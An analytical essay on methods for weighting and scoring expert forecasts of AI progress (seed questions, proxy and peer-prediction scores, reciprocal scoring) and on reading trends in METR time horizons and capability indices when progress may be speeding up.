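The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that experience produces reliable judgement only when the same signs lead to the same results regularly enough to be learned, and when people have long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players have both conditions, while people who forecast politics years ahead have neither. Someone who forecasts next quarter's benchmark scores gets feedback, but the regularities may change while they are learning them. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can practise forecasting its arrival and learn from the results.

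Some ways to improve forecasts don't require waiting for outcomes. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that training in probability made forecasters more accurate in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world events. SAGE's half-hour course seems to have helped too. The effect of practice is harder to isolate because people who do well have more reason to keep forecasting.

Expecting a score also helps. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast the weather, oil prices, COVID-19 cases and similar quantities less than four weeks ahead. One group knew that the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100. A control group knew that the organisers would draw the winners at random. Nobody got feedback between the ten questions, yet the median score was −0.53 in the first group and −0.34 in the control group. (These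 are standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better.)

The same study suggests that a good track record carries over to new topics. Seventeen superforecasters identified in an earlier tournament had a median score of −0.87. They also typically spent over two hours on the survey, while the others spent about 40 minutes, so effort may explain part of their advantage. But a participant in the Good Judgment Project estimates in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that a track record needs about 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck, which took nine months in that tournament.

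### Seed questions

An organiser can get a track record for each expert sooner by asking questions whose answers the organiser already knows but the experts don't. Roger Cooke's classical model uses these seed questions to decide how much weight each expert gets. As McAndrew and colleagues describe it, the method compares each expert's probabilities with the true answers, gives better-calibrated experts more weight and drops anyone who falls below a threshold.

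In the usual version, experts state their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each seed question. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the answers will fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. The organiser compares these expected shares, pᵢ, with the observed shares, sᵢ, by calculating

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where N is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. The organiser multiplies it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, since otherwise people could earn high weights with ranges too wide to be useful.

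Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, and their 90% ranges miss two, four and six of the answers. If half of each expert's misses are above the range and half below, and the other answers fall evenly on either side of the median, the calibration scores are 0.83, 0.10 and 0.002. With a threshold of 0.05, the third expert gets no weight. If the first two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets about eight times as much weight as the second. That is a large difference to base on ten questions, because an overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain 70% of answers would still miss two or fewer out of ten about 38% of the time.

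The method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions that matter. In 2008, Clemen questioned whether its weights beat equal weights on seed questions that weren't used to set them. In 2017, Colson and Cooke reported, from a larger set of studies, that they usually did. Neither result settles whether the assumption holds, because both concern performance on seed questions.

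For an AI panel, good seed questions would be about test results that a company or evaluator has obtained but not yet published. Experts couldn't look up the answers, and a language model couldn't have memorised them. But someone might do well on these questions because they know today's systems, without being good at predicting how fast AI will improve.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

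Proxy scores don't require resolved questions. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome in the Brier score with an estimate of the event's probability, such as the crowd's pooled forecast. If a forecaster gives probability y and the proxy is t, the score is (y − t)².

Let q be the true probability, and suppose that the proxy is on average too high by b. The expected score is then

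(y − q − b)² + var(t).

The variance is the same for everyone, so the forecaster closest to q + b gets the best expected score. When the bias b is zero, that is the forecaster closest to the truth, q. When b isn't zero, asking more questions with the same bias only makes the organiser more confident in the wrong ranking.

A good proxy is less noisy than an outcome. Suppose two people forecast 60% and 70%, and the true probability is 70%. The better forecaster will score higher on a single outcome only 70% of the time, but she will always score higher against a proxy above 65%.

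Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scores on 98 questions from the 2013–14 season of the Good Judgment Project, using the crowd's mean forecast, extremised by a factor of 2, as the proxy. They tried to identify the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs with at least 60 questions in common. Scores on two separate sets of 30 resolved questions favoured the same person 71% of the time. If each set identifies the better forecaster with probability c, the two sets agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², so c is about 0.82. Proxy scores on 30 questions identified the better forecaster with an estimated probability of 0.73.

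With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcomes at predicting who would forecast well. An organiser can also calculate proxy scores on questions that haven't resolved yet. Used this way, 30 proxy scores predicted who would do better on those same questions as accurately as outcomes from 30 other questions did.

Surrogate scores go further and correct for errors in the stand-in. Suppose that a provisional announcement says whether an AI system has passed a test, and that it's wrong 20% of the time whichever answer is true. For someone who forecast 90%, the surrogate score is

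[0.8 × (Brier score if the announcement is right) − 0.2 × (Brier score if it is wrong)]/0.6.

This comes to −0.257 if the announcement says yes and 1.077 if it says no. If the true answer is yes, the forecaster gets the first score 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The average is 0.01, the same Brier score they would have received from the true outcome. Individual scores vary widely, though, so the method needs many questions. It also needs the error rates, and *Replication Markets* (2020) identifies finding a stand-in with known error rates as the remaining challenge.

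*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) describes a way to estimate those rates from the forecasts themselves. It also describes scores that reward people for agreeing with a randomly chosen peer more often than they would by chance. These peer-prediction methods assume that the questions are similar to one another and that forecasters' evidence is independent once we know the outcome. A panel forecasting AI capabilities violates the second assumption if its members have all studied METR's chart.

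Wang and colleagues tried five peer-based scores on 14 data sets. For each set, they averaged the forecasts of the top-scoring tenth of forecasters, or of the top ten people if that was more. These averaged forecasts had an average Brier score between 0.111 and 0.115 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for the mean of everyone's forecasts. The choice among the five peer-based scores made little difference.

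The gains were less consistent on data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, perhaps because each person had answered fewer questions. On one of its three data sets, the simple mean beat all five methods. On another data set, in which 20 people answered 90 questions, every method scored between 0.261 and 0.268, which was worse than the simple mean (0.237) and worse than always answering 50%.

The majority was right on only 62% of the questions in that last data set, compared with 90% to 96% in the four from the Good Judgment Project. Peer-based scores can still help when the majority is often wrong, since four of the five methods beat the simple mean on a set where the majority was right only 58% of the time. But the successes in geopolitics came from crowds that were already right about most questions, and we don't know whether crowds forecasting AI are too.

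### How a correct dissenter can come last

Suppose four panellists rely on the same chart and give an AI milestone probabilities of 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. A fifth has tested an unreleased system and says 70%, which is the true probability. The panel's mean is 26%, and extremising it by a factor of 2 gives a proxy of 11%.

| Forecast | Proxy score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.57 |
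| 15% (two people) | 0.002 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.008 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 0.348 | 0.21 |

Lower is better in both columns, so the proxy ranks the panel in the reverse of the correct order. Using the unextremised 26% as the proxy would change the order of the other four but leave the dissenter last. If the organiser drops the panellist with the worst proxy score, the pooled forecast falls from 26% to 15%, further from the truth.

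Defenders of proxy scores can reply that nobody should judge a forecaster on one question. Most lone dissenters are wrong, and a crowd's average forecast is usually closer to the truth than most of its members' forecasts. Over many questions, forecasters who stay close to that average should tend to be more accurate.

This is right as long as the crowd's errors mostly cancel. Scoring against a proxy identifies the better of two forecasters whenever the proxy and the true probability are on the same side of the midpoint between the two forecasts. The midpoint between 15% and 70% is 42.5%, and the panel's shared reliance on the chart put the proxy on the wrong side. If the other four had made independent errors and said 45%, 60%, 80% and 95%, the mean would have been 70% and the fifth panellist would have scored best against it.

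On the 2022 tournament's Mathematical Olympiad question, a proxy score based on the superforecasters' or the experts' forecast would have penalised anyone who thought success was likely. Proxy scores are safer for finding careless forecasters, because random answers will usually be far from any reasonable crowd's forecast.

If the proxy comes from a trend line instead, panellists who agree with the trend would score best and get more weight. A hybrid also adds the trend line itself to the pool, so the trend would count twice and the panel would lose much of the independent judgement it was consulted for.

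### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for how closely they predict another skilled group's median forecast. The organiser recruits people with strong track records and divides them into groups that can't communicate. Karger and colleagues argue that if forecasters expect the other group to be careful and accurate, their best strategy is to give their own honest estimate.

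But forecasters rewarded for matching each other could also win by all being lazy in the same way. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, with a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero, all use a number from a quick search, or all model the question seriously. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one person will always do the work, and that careful work leads to the same answer, only the serious answer remains stable. The second condition is hard to meet in AI, where experts can disagree as widely as LEAP's did about the Millennium Prize Problems.

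Their formal model shows how the reward can distort forecasts. Suppose that a forecaster cares about being right with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. Her best answer is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average)/(α + π).

The two estimates are equal if she expects the others to be unbiased. If she expects them to be too low by b, she lowers her own answer by πb/(α + π), which is three quarters of b when π is three times α. A bigger prize encourages more work but also gives her more reason to copy the mistake she expects the others to make. Karger and colleagues reply that it makes little sense to expect bias from people with strong records. This is reasonable where the records cover the subject, but few people have a long record on AI.

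The model also leaves out public evidence, such as a well-known chart. Morris and Shin showed in 2002 that people who want to match one another give public information too much weight, because they know everyone else has seen it. Suppose the chart and each forecaster's private evidence are equally informative. A forecaster reporting her honest estimate would weight them equally, but if matching the others made up three quarters of her incentive, she would give the chart 80% of the weight and her own evidence 20%. Reciprocal scoring can therefore increase the correlation between forecasts that an organiser wants to keep independent.

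Private information causes a related problem, since a forecaster has no reason to use what she thinks the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the whole team has a 0.5% chance of missing it (0.9⁵⁰). If each has only a 1% chance, the team has a 61% chance of missing it. A confidential test result may be impossible for any of them to find. Even if one person finds the fact, the team's median won't move much unless the others believe it.

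To deal with laziness and cheating, Karger and colleagues recommend keeping team membership anonymous, requiring visible contributions to the discussion and using more than two teams. These measures don't help when honest people all make the same mistake.

In the experiment with the $100 prizes, a third group could win by coming closest to the superforecasters' answers. Its median score was −0.52, almost the same as the −0.53 of the group rewarded for accuracy. When the researchers scored the full ranges of forecasts instead of only the medians, the third group did somewhat worse, scoring −0.51 compared with −0.61 for the accuracy group. So people worked about as hard for a peer-based score and were nearly as accurate. But the superforecasters were good at these short-range questions, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when people try to match a group that is wrong.

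In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how much 13 policies would reduce deaths. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and some 317,000 people had died that year by late September. Agreement between two careful teams therefore isn't strong evidence that either is right. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although the average difference was only 15%.

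### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed a method that can select an answer given by a minority. People answer a question and predict how others will answer it, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than they predicted. For example, many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. Those who know that it's Harrisburg also expect many people to say Philadelphia. Harrisburg therefore gets more votes than people predicted, so the method selects it even if it doesn't get the most votes.

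A version for probabilities, which Wang and colleagues call minimal pivoting, doubles the mean forecast and subtracts the mean prediction of other people's forecasts. Suppose everyone in our panel of five, including the dissenter, expects the others' forecasts to average about 15%. The mean forecast is 26%, so the adjusted forecast is 2 × 26% − 15% = 37%, which is closer than the mean to the true 70%.

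The method assumes that people who disagree with the majority and understand its view know something the majority doesn't. If the fifth panellist were a crank who correctly predicted that nobody would agree with him, the same calculation would move the pool towards a bad forecast. A defender could answer that people with poorly founded opinions often overestimate how many others share them. If the crank expected the others to average 50%, the adjusted forecast would be only 30%. But people who follow AI debates closely usually know what the other side thinks, whether or not they have better evidence.

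Wang and colleagues tested minimal pivoting on the seven data sets that included people's predictions of one another's answers. It beat the simple mean on four and lost on three. Its average Brier score across all seven works out at 0.211, compared with 0.205 for the simple mean (lower is better), so asking people the extra question didn't improve accuracy.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

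Many AI questions resolve within months. An organiser can ask about the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year, the time horizon of the next model that METR tests, or the share of OpenAI's research tasks that the company says its agents can complete. Such questions would build a record much faster than questions about transformative AI, though a single model release may settle several at once. They would also give forecasters feedback from actual outcomes, which peer-based scores can't provide.

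This record is useful for long-range forecasts only if the same people are good at both. Suppose that the better of two short-range forecasters is also the better long-range forecaster with probability s, and that we identify the better short-range forecaster with probability c. We then choose the better long-range forecaster with probability

cs + (1 − c)(1 − s).

With Witkowski and colleagues' estimates for 30 questions, c is 0.82 using outcomes and 0.73 using proxy scores. If s is 0.9, we choose correctly 76% of the time with outcomes and 68% with proxies. If s is 0.6, the figures are 56% and 55%, and even perfect knowledge of short-range skill would give only 60%, so measuring skill more precisely helps little when it carries over poorly.

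Good habits, such as looking for base rates and updating on new evidence, should help at any range. The superforecasters' results in Karger and colleagues' experiment suggest that these habits work on unfamiliar topics, at least a few weeks ahead. But success on short-range AI questions comes mostly from extending the current trend correctly, while success on long-range questions depends more on judging whether the trend will last and what AI systems will be able to do outside tests. While a trend continues, someone who extrapolates it without thinking will have as good a record as someone who understands why it continues.

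The 2022 tournament should eventually provide direct evidence, because its organisers plan to compare people's accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. So far, short-run accuracy has not correlated with beliefs about long-run risk, which gives an organiser no reason to favour either optimists or pessimists. The forecasters most and least concerned about AI risk also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes would provide little evidence about which side is right. An organiser should therefore look for short-run questions on which people with different long-run views disagree.

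The tournament also measured how well participants predicted each other's views, as a possible early sign of long-range reliability. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. They may have been better forecasters in general, or their views may have been closer to those of the people they were predicting.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about whether and when computers will have subjective experiences. They found no clear link between how accurately the experts predicted their peers' answers and about 50 of their own other answers. Four correlations passed the usual significance test, but chance alone would produce two or three, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Caviola and Saad add that people may predict their peers well because they know who is likely to be in the sample.

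Short-range records could still be valuable even if they only help with forecasts a few years ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that modest improvements would be worthwhile even if confined to forecasts of one to five years. The experts' median date for LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks falls within that range. For a question about 2040 or 2050, an organiser would have to rely on an untested assumption about how far skill carries over, so the weights should stay closer to equal.

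## Base rates and trends when the technology changes quickly

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases, called the reference class. The forecaster has to choose the reference class, and that choice can determine the forecast. By METR's estimates, no AI model released between 2019 and 2025 had a 50% time horizon above eight hours. A forecaster who took those seven years as the reference class could have used Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an event that has happened in k of n trials at (k + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of a model passing eight hours in 2026 would then be 1/9, or 11%. But the horizons had been growing. Lee lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. If the horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would reach eight hours around June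 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours that February.

Counting years assumes a stable level, meaning that an event happens about as often now as it used to. AI capabilities have no stable level, but they may have a stable growth rate, as a fitted exponential assumes. A forecaster can instead assume a stable relation between inputs and results. For example, each tenfold increase in computing power might double the horizon a fixed number of times. If computing power then grew half as fast, the horizon would double half as often, even though the relation hadn't changed.

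Drift is a change over time in the process being forecast that makes past data a poor guide to the future. Whether AI is drifting depends on what the forecaster assumed would stay the same. If progress is exponential at a steady rate, a forecast based on that growth rate still works, but one that uses a base rate counted over past years does not.

Growth rates differ widely between measures. Time horizons usually refer to models that can write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models without it on 43 benchmarks. Under this condition, leading models such as GPT-5.5 have a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. That growth rate is the relevant base rate for a question about what models can do without visible reasoning, and METR's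 much faster rate would mislead.

A measured success rate can also change because the mix of tasks changes. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involve writing code for running and serving models. Suppose staff give agents equal numbers of each, then come to trust the agents more and assign three coding tasks for every monitoring task. Overall success falls from 52% to 39%, even though the agents' abilities haven't changed. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns of this problem.

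### METR's doubling times

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that the doubling had sped up in 2024. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of tasks in January, it compared doubling times on the two suites. A doubling time of d days means that the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) a year. Brackets give 95% intervals where METR published them.

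| Data used | Doubling time, old suite | Growth a year | Doubling time, new suite | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

The new suite's figure since 2019 uses old estimates for models released before 2023. If two forecasters start from the same horizon, but one uses the top right-hand figure and the other uses the bottom right-hand figure, their forecasts will differ by a factor of nearly 5 after one year and 23 after two.

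Changing the tasks alone raised the estimated growth since 2024 from tenfold to 17-fold a year. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

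Newer figures suggest that a doubling time of 89 days was on the short side. The writer Poleg, who charts METR's results file, gives 188 days for the whole period, still close to seven months, and a much shorter 129 days since 2023. Faisal relays a figure of 3.6 months from METR's November update, which is again tenfold growth a year. That update changed the tasks once more, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from changes in AI.

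### Choosing a window

The estimated growth rate depends on how far back the forecaster looks. A shorter window reflects a change in the trend sooner, because less of the older data dilutes it, but it leaves fewer data points to estimate the rate from.

A fitted trend line is slow to reflect a recent change in pace. If we plot the horizon on a log scale and fit a straight line to a window of T years, the slope, in doublings a year, is a weighted average of the pace at each moment in the window. The weight on a moment t years after the start is proportional to t(T − t), which is zero at both ends. If a new pace covers the last fraction u of the window, its weight in the fitted slope is 3u² − 2u³. One year of faster growth at the end of a seven-year window therefore has a weight of less than 6%.

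To estimate the noise, suppose METR measures four leading models a year, each with a standard error of half a doubling, which is about what its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes) implies. The slope fitted to T years of data then has a standard error of about 0.87/T^1.5. The table compares a case where the true pace stayed the same with one where it rose from two doublings a year to four exactly a year ago.

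| Window | Average fitted pace after the change | Typical error after the change | Typical error if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 years | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 3.0 | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| 3 years | 2.5 | 1.49 | 0.17 |
| 7 years | 2.1 | 1.89 | 0.05 |

After the change, the best window of data starts slightly before it, because including half a year of older data removes more noise than it adds bias. But nobody knows the date of the change in advance. A forecaster who tries several starting dates and keeps the one with the steepest line will usually overestimate the pace.

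The newest models matter most when the window is short, and METR's estimates for them are the least precise. Suppose the window holds eight evenly spaced models over two years, and the last is Claude Opus 4.6. Moving its time horizon estimate from 12 hours to either end of its interval, 5.3 or 66 hours, changes a slope of 4 doublings a year to 3.7 or 4.7. Uncertainty about this one model therefore puts estimated annual growth anywhere from 13 to 26 times. Discarding every estimate above 16 hours, where METR considered its task suite unreliable, flattens the trend, because as true horizons approach that limit, low estimates stay in the data and high ones drop out.

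### Epoch's index and saturated benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model with capability C scores

σ(α(C − D))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and α depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. They estimated all the values of C, D and α together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models needn't have taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests they took.

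The formula also explains why steady improvement looks like a plateau as scores on a benchmark approach 100%. When a model scores s, a small gain in capability raises the score by αs(1 − s) times that gain, which is about a fifth as much at 95% as at 50%. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them yet.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. When they convert this into time horizons, the horizons grow about 7.6 times a year, with a range of 5 to 12 times. This roughly matches METR's pace since 2023 but doesn't independently confirm it, because the conversion was fitted to METR's horizons. Their method also reduces capability to a single number, and Claude models did better than it predicted on coding and worse on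 a test that involves images.

Even the index may not follow a single straight line. Epoch AI examined four measures, including the index, and found that several clearly accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because developers can't train models on them as easily by reinforcement learning. Epoch estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian report. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rate has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

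### A faster pace or a single jump

Anthropic's version of the index, the main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), has risen much faster. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. If the normal pace was 20% higher than in that period, the speed-up is 1.6 times.

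Rapid progress over one year can come from a lasting increase in pace or from a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph, gives a recent trend of 29 points a year, which makes the earlier one about 15. Next year should bring another 29 points if the pace has changed for good, but only 15 if the extra 14 came from one unusually good family of models. By the rule of thumb that five points double the 80% horizon, the horizon would grow about 56-fold in the first case and eightfold in the second.

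The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a jump at Claude Mythos. The case for a lasting change relies on a few models that Anthropic hasn't released. dprkay suspects that two of these are versions of public models with the same release dates, so they may add less evidence than they seem to. The post finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace fits well. That would mean about 25 points next year and a 32-fold longer horizon, so even this compromise leaves the forecast far from settled.

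People also disagree about whether the relation between inputs and results has changed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and attributes roughly 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it, and adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with rivals. If inputs explain the speed-up, the faster pace will last only as long as they keep growing at the faster rate. If AI is doing more of the research, better models could sustain or increase the pace. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right because of the redactions.

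### When people should override the trend

All this seems to call for human judgement, because people can hear about a change that a line fitted to earlier data can't reflect, and adjust the forecast. Their adjustments help only if they notice real breaks in the trend, judge their size and avoid reacting to breaks that haven't happened.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to override a formula in 1954. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should obviously ignore the formula, because the injury is certain, the formula leaves it out, and everyone knows that a broken leg would keep him at home. Such cases must be uncommon, since Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons of clinicians with formulas and found the formulas at least as accurate in nearly all of them.

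When real breaks in a trend are rare, false alarms outnumber them. Suppose that 5% of forecasts involve a real break, and that an expert notices 80% of these but also sees a break in 10% of ordinary cases. Only about 30% of the breaks the expert sees are real. Overriding the formula whenever the expert sees a break therefore helps only if the average gain from doing so when the break is real is more than about 2.4 times the average loss when it is a false alarm.

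In 2009, Fildes and colleagues analysed over 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose staff could adjust a computer's figures. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Upward adjustments were less likely to help than downward ones. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy, plausibly because people make large changes when they have definite information, such as a planned promotion, and small ones when they merely feel that the number looks wrong.

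An adjustment doesn't need to be the right size to help. If the model's forecast is too low by d and someone raises it by a, the squared error changes from d² to (d − a)², which is an improvement for any a between zero and 2d. People who get the direction right can therefore improve the forecast even if they underreact or adjust by almost twice the right amount. This makes the argument for human judgement stronger than it first appears. The main danger is adjusting when d is close to zero, because even a small adjustment can then exceed 2d and make the forecast worse.

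In the 2020 recession, economists knew about the lockdowns, but models fitted to earlier years had no data on them. *Incorporating judgment in forecasting models in times of crisis* (2024) tests a way to combine expert and model forecasts of growth in 12 countries. The forecaster adds the expert's forecast to the model's data as if it were an actual observation, and adds a variable such as the square of a time trend so that the model can fit that forecast more closely. The final forecast, a simple average of the refitted model's forecast and the expert's, was more accurate than the same average using the original model.

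The method gives the expert more than half of the weight. In ordinary regression, adding the expert's forecast as an observation moves the refitted forecast a fraction h (the observation's leverage) of the way towards it. Averaging the refitted forecast with the expert's therefore gives the expert a total weight of (1 + h)/2. For a model with a trend and its square, fitted to 19 past years, h is 0.37 and the expert's weight is 69%. If that model alone predicted growth of 2% and the expert predicted −6%, the method would give −3.5%, whereas equal weights would give −2%.

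Listening more to experts worked in 2020, but everyone could see the break that year. We can't tell from the study how often the same method would do harm in ordinary years. The 12 countries also suffered the same shock. If their forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 12 countries would be equivalent to about two independent cases.

### Do people judge breaks in AI well?

AI progress has had few breaks in trend as clear as a lockdown. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviews her January forecast of the 50% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat under 20 hours. She knew that the pace might have increased, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80% chance of less than about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and her forecast looked far too low to her. If GPT-6 Astra's reported work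 week means about 40 hours on a comparable measure, her adjustment improved on the trend but covered only around a third of the gap between the trend and the result.

Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied much more. thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity isn't the same as a whole company's pace. Being close to the change evidently didn't help people judge how much it sped up the company.

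METR's report led many forecasters to expect faster progress. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, as now expecting a 2027 intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks many of these revisions should have come months earlier, but worries that some go too far. Different forecasters could have revised too late or too far, and the same forecaster could have done both at different times.

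A forecaster's revisions can show signs of overreaction before the outcome is known. If she uses evidence correctly, nobody can predict the direction of her next revision from her earlier ones. For a question she starts at probability p, the squares of all her revisions up to the outcome should therefore add up to p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.21 when p is 30%. Someone who goes from 30% to 60%, back to 25% and up to 55% has already reached 0.30. This can happen by chance on one question, but an average above p(1 − p) across many questions is a sign of overreaction.

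Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest the opposite mistake. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart. One such move may be a fair response to a surprising year, but if the date moves earlier in every survey, respondents are probably still giving too much weight to the old pace of progress.

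Writing down beforehand what would count as a break in the trend should reduce both mistakes. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers tied to observable facts, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. An organiser could also write down how far the forecast will move when a trigger occurs. Outsiders must be able to check whether a trigger has occurred, and they cannot check the redacted evidence at Anthropic.

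### Combining forecasts as insurance

People spot breaks in a trend unreliably, so a forecast that does tolerably well with or without one is useful. Suppose a forecaster averages the slopes from the one-year and seven-year windows. If the pace doubled a year ago, the average has a squared error of 1.08, compared with 3.57 for the long window alone. If nothing changed, its squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.75 for the short window alone. The average has the lowest expected squared error of the three whenever the chance that the pace has changed is between 7% and 63%.

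Averaging the long and short windows protects against a break in the trend because they fail in different circumstances. The LEAP experts' forecast for 2026 matched METR's older pace, so pooling it with a line fitted to recent data would give the same kind of protection, even if the experts had failed to notice the change. A panel that had adopted the recent trend would not add this protection.

Another remedy, which economists call intercept correction, is to shift the model's next forecast by its latest error. This corrects for bias using a single outcome, so it helps only if the process has jumped by more than the model's typical error.

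By that rule, Claude Opus 4.6 was a borderline case. The seven-month doubling trend implied about 6.4 hours at its release. The estimate of 12 hours was roughly 0.9 doublings higher, and the interval around that estimate implies a standard error of about the same size. A forecaster had no clear reason to choose between raising the whole trend line to the new estimate and leaving it in place, so raising it halfway would have been reasonable.

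In tests on European electricity demand, Kim and colleagues found that using such a correction alone raised the mean squared error by up to 102% where the original forecast was already accurate. They also cite a 2024 result by Castle and colleagues showing that a model can describe a past shift well and still forecast worse than one that omits it. Combining the corrected and uncorrected forecasts kept the increases in error small.

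### Discounting old errors

A break can also change which source should get more weight, so many weighting schemes count recent errors more than old ones. The usual method multiplies each past error by λ, a number slightly below 1, every time a new outcome is known. With λ = 0.9, an error counts for about half as much after six or seven more outcomes.

Suppose a trend line's squared error was 0.5 lower than the crowd's on each of 20 questions, but has been 0.5 higher on each question since the trend broke. If all outcomes count equally, the crowd needs 20 new outcomes to catch up, which takes ten years at two independent outcomes a year. If each new outcome multiplies the weight of earlier ones by λ = 0.9, the crowd needs six outcomes, or three years. With λ = 0.7, it needs two, or one year.

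Discounting also shrinks the effective record. Discounting at 0.7 reduces ten outcomes to the equivalent of about 5.4 and raises the penalty for estimating a weight between two sources from 12.5% to about 30%. Discounting at 0.9 leaves the equivalent of 9.2 outcomes, so a mild discount loses little information. Kim and colleagues describe a 2024 paper in which Bernaciak and Griffin let λ itself vary, but ten outcomes provide almost no information about how it should vary.

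A related rule, fixed share, keeps any source from losing nearly all its weight. After each update, the organiser takes a small fraction of the total weight and divides it equally among the sources. If the fraction is 5% and there are two sources, neither source's weight can fall below 2.5%, so a source that did badly before a break can recover quickly afterwards.

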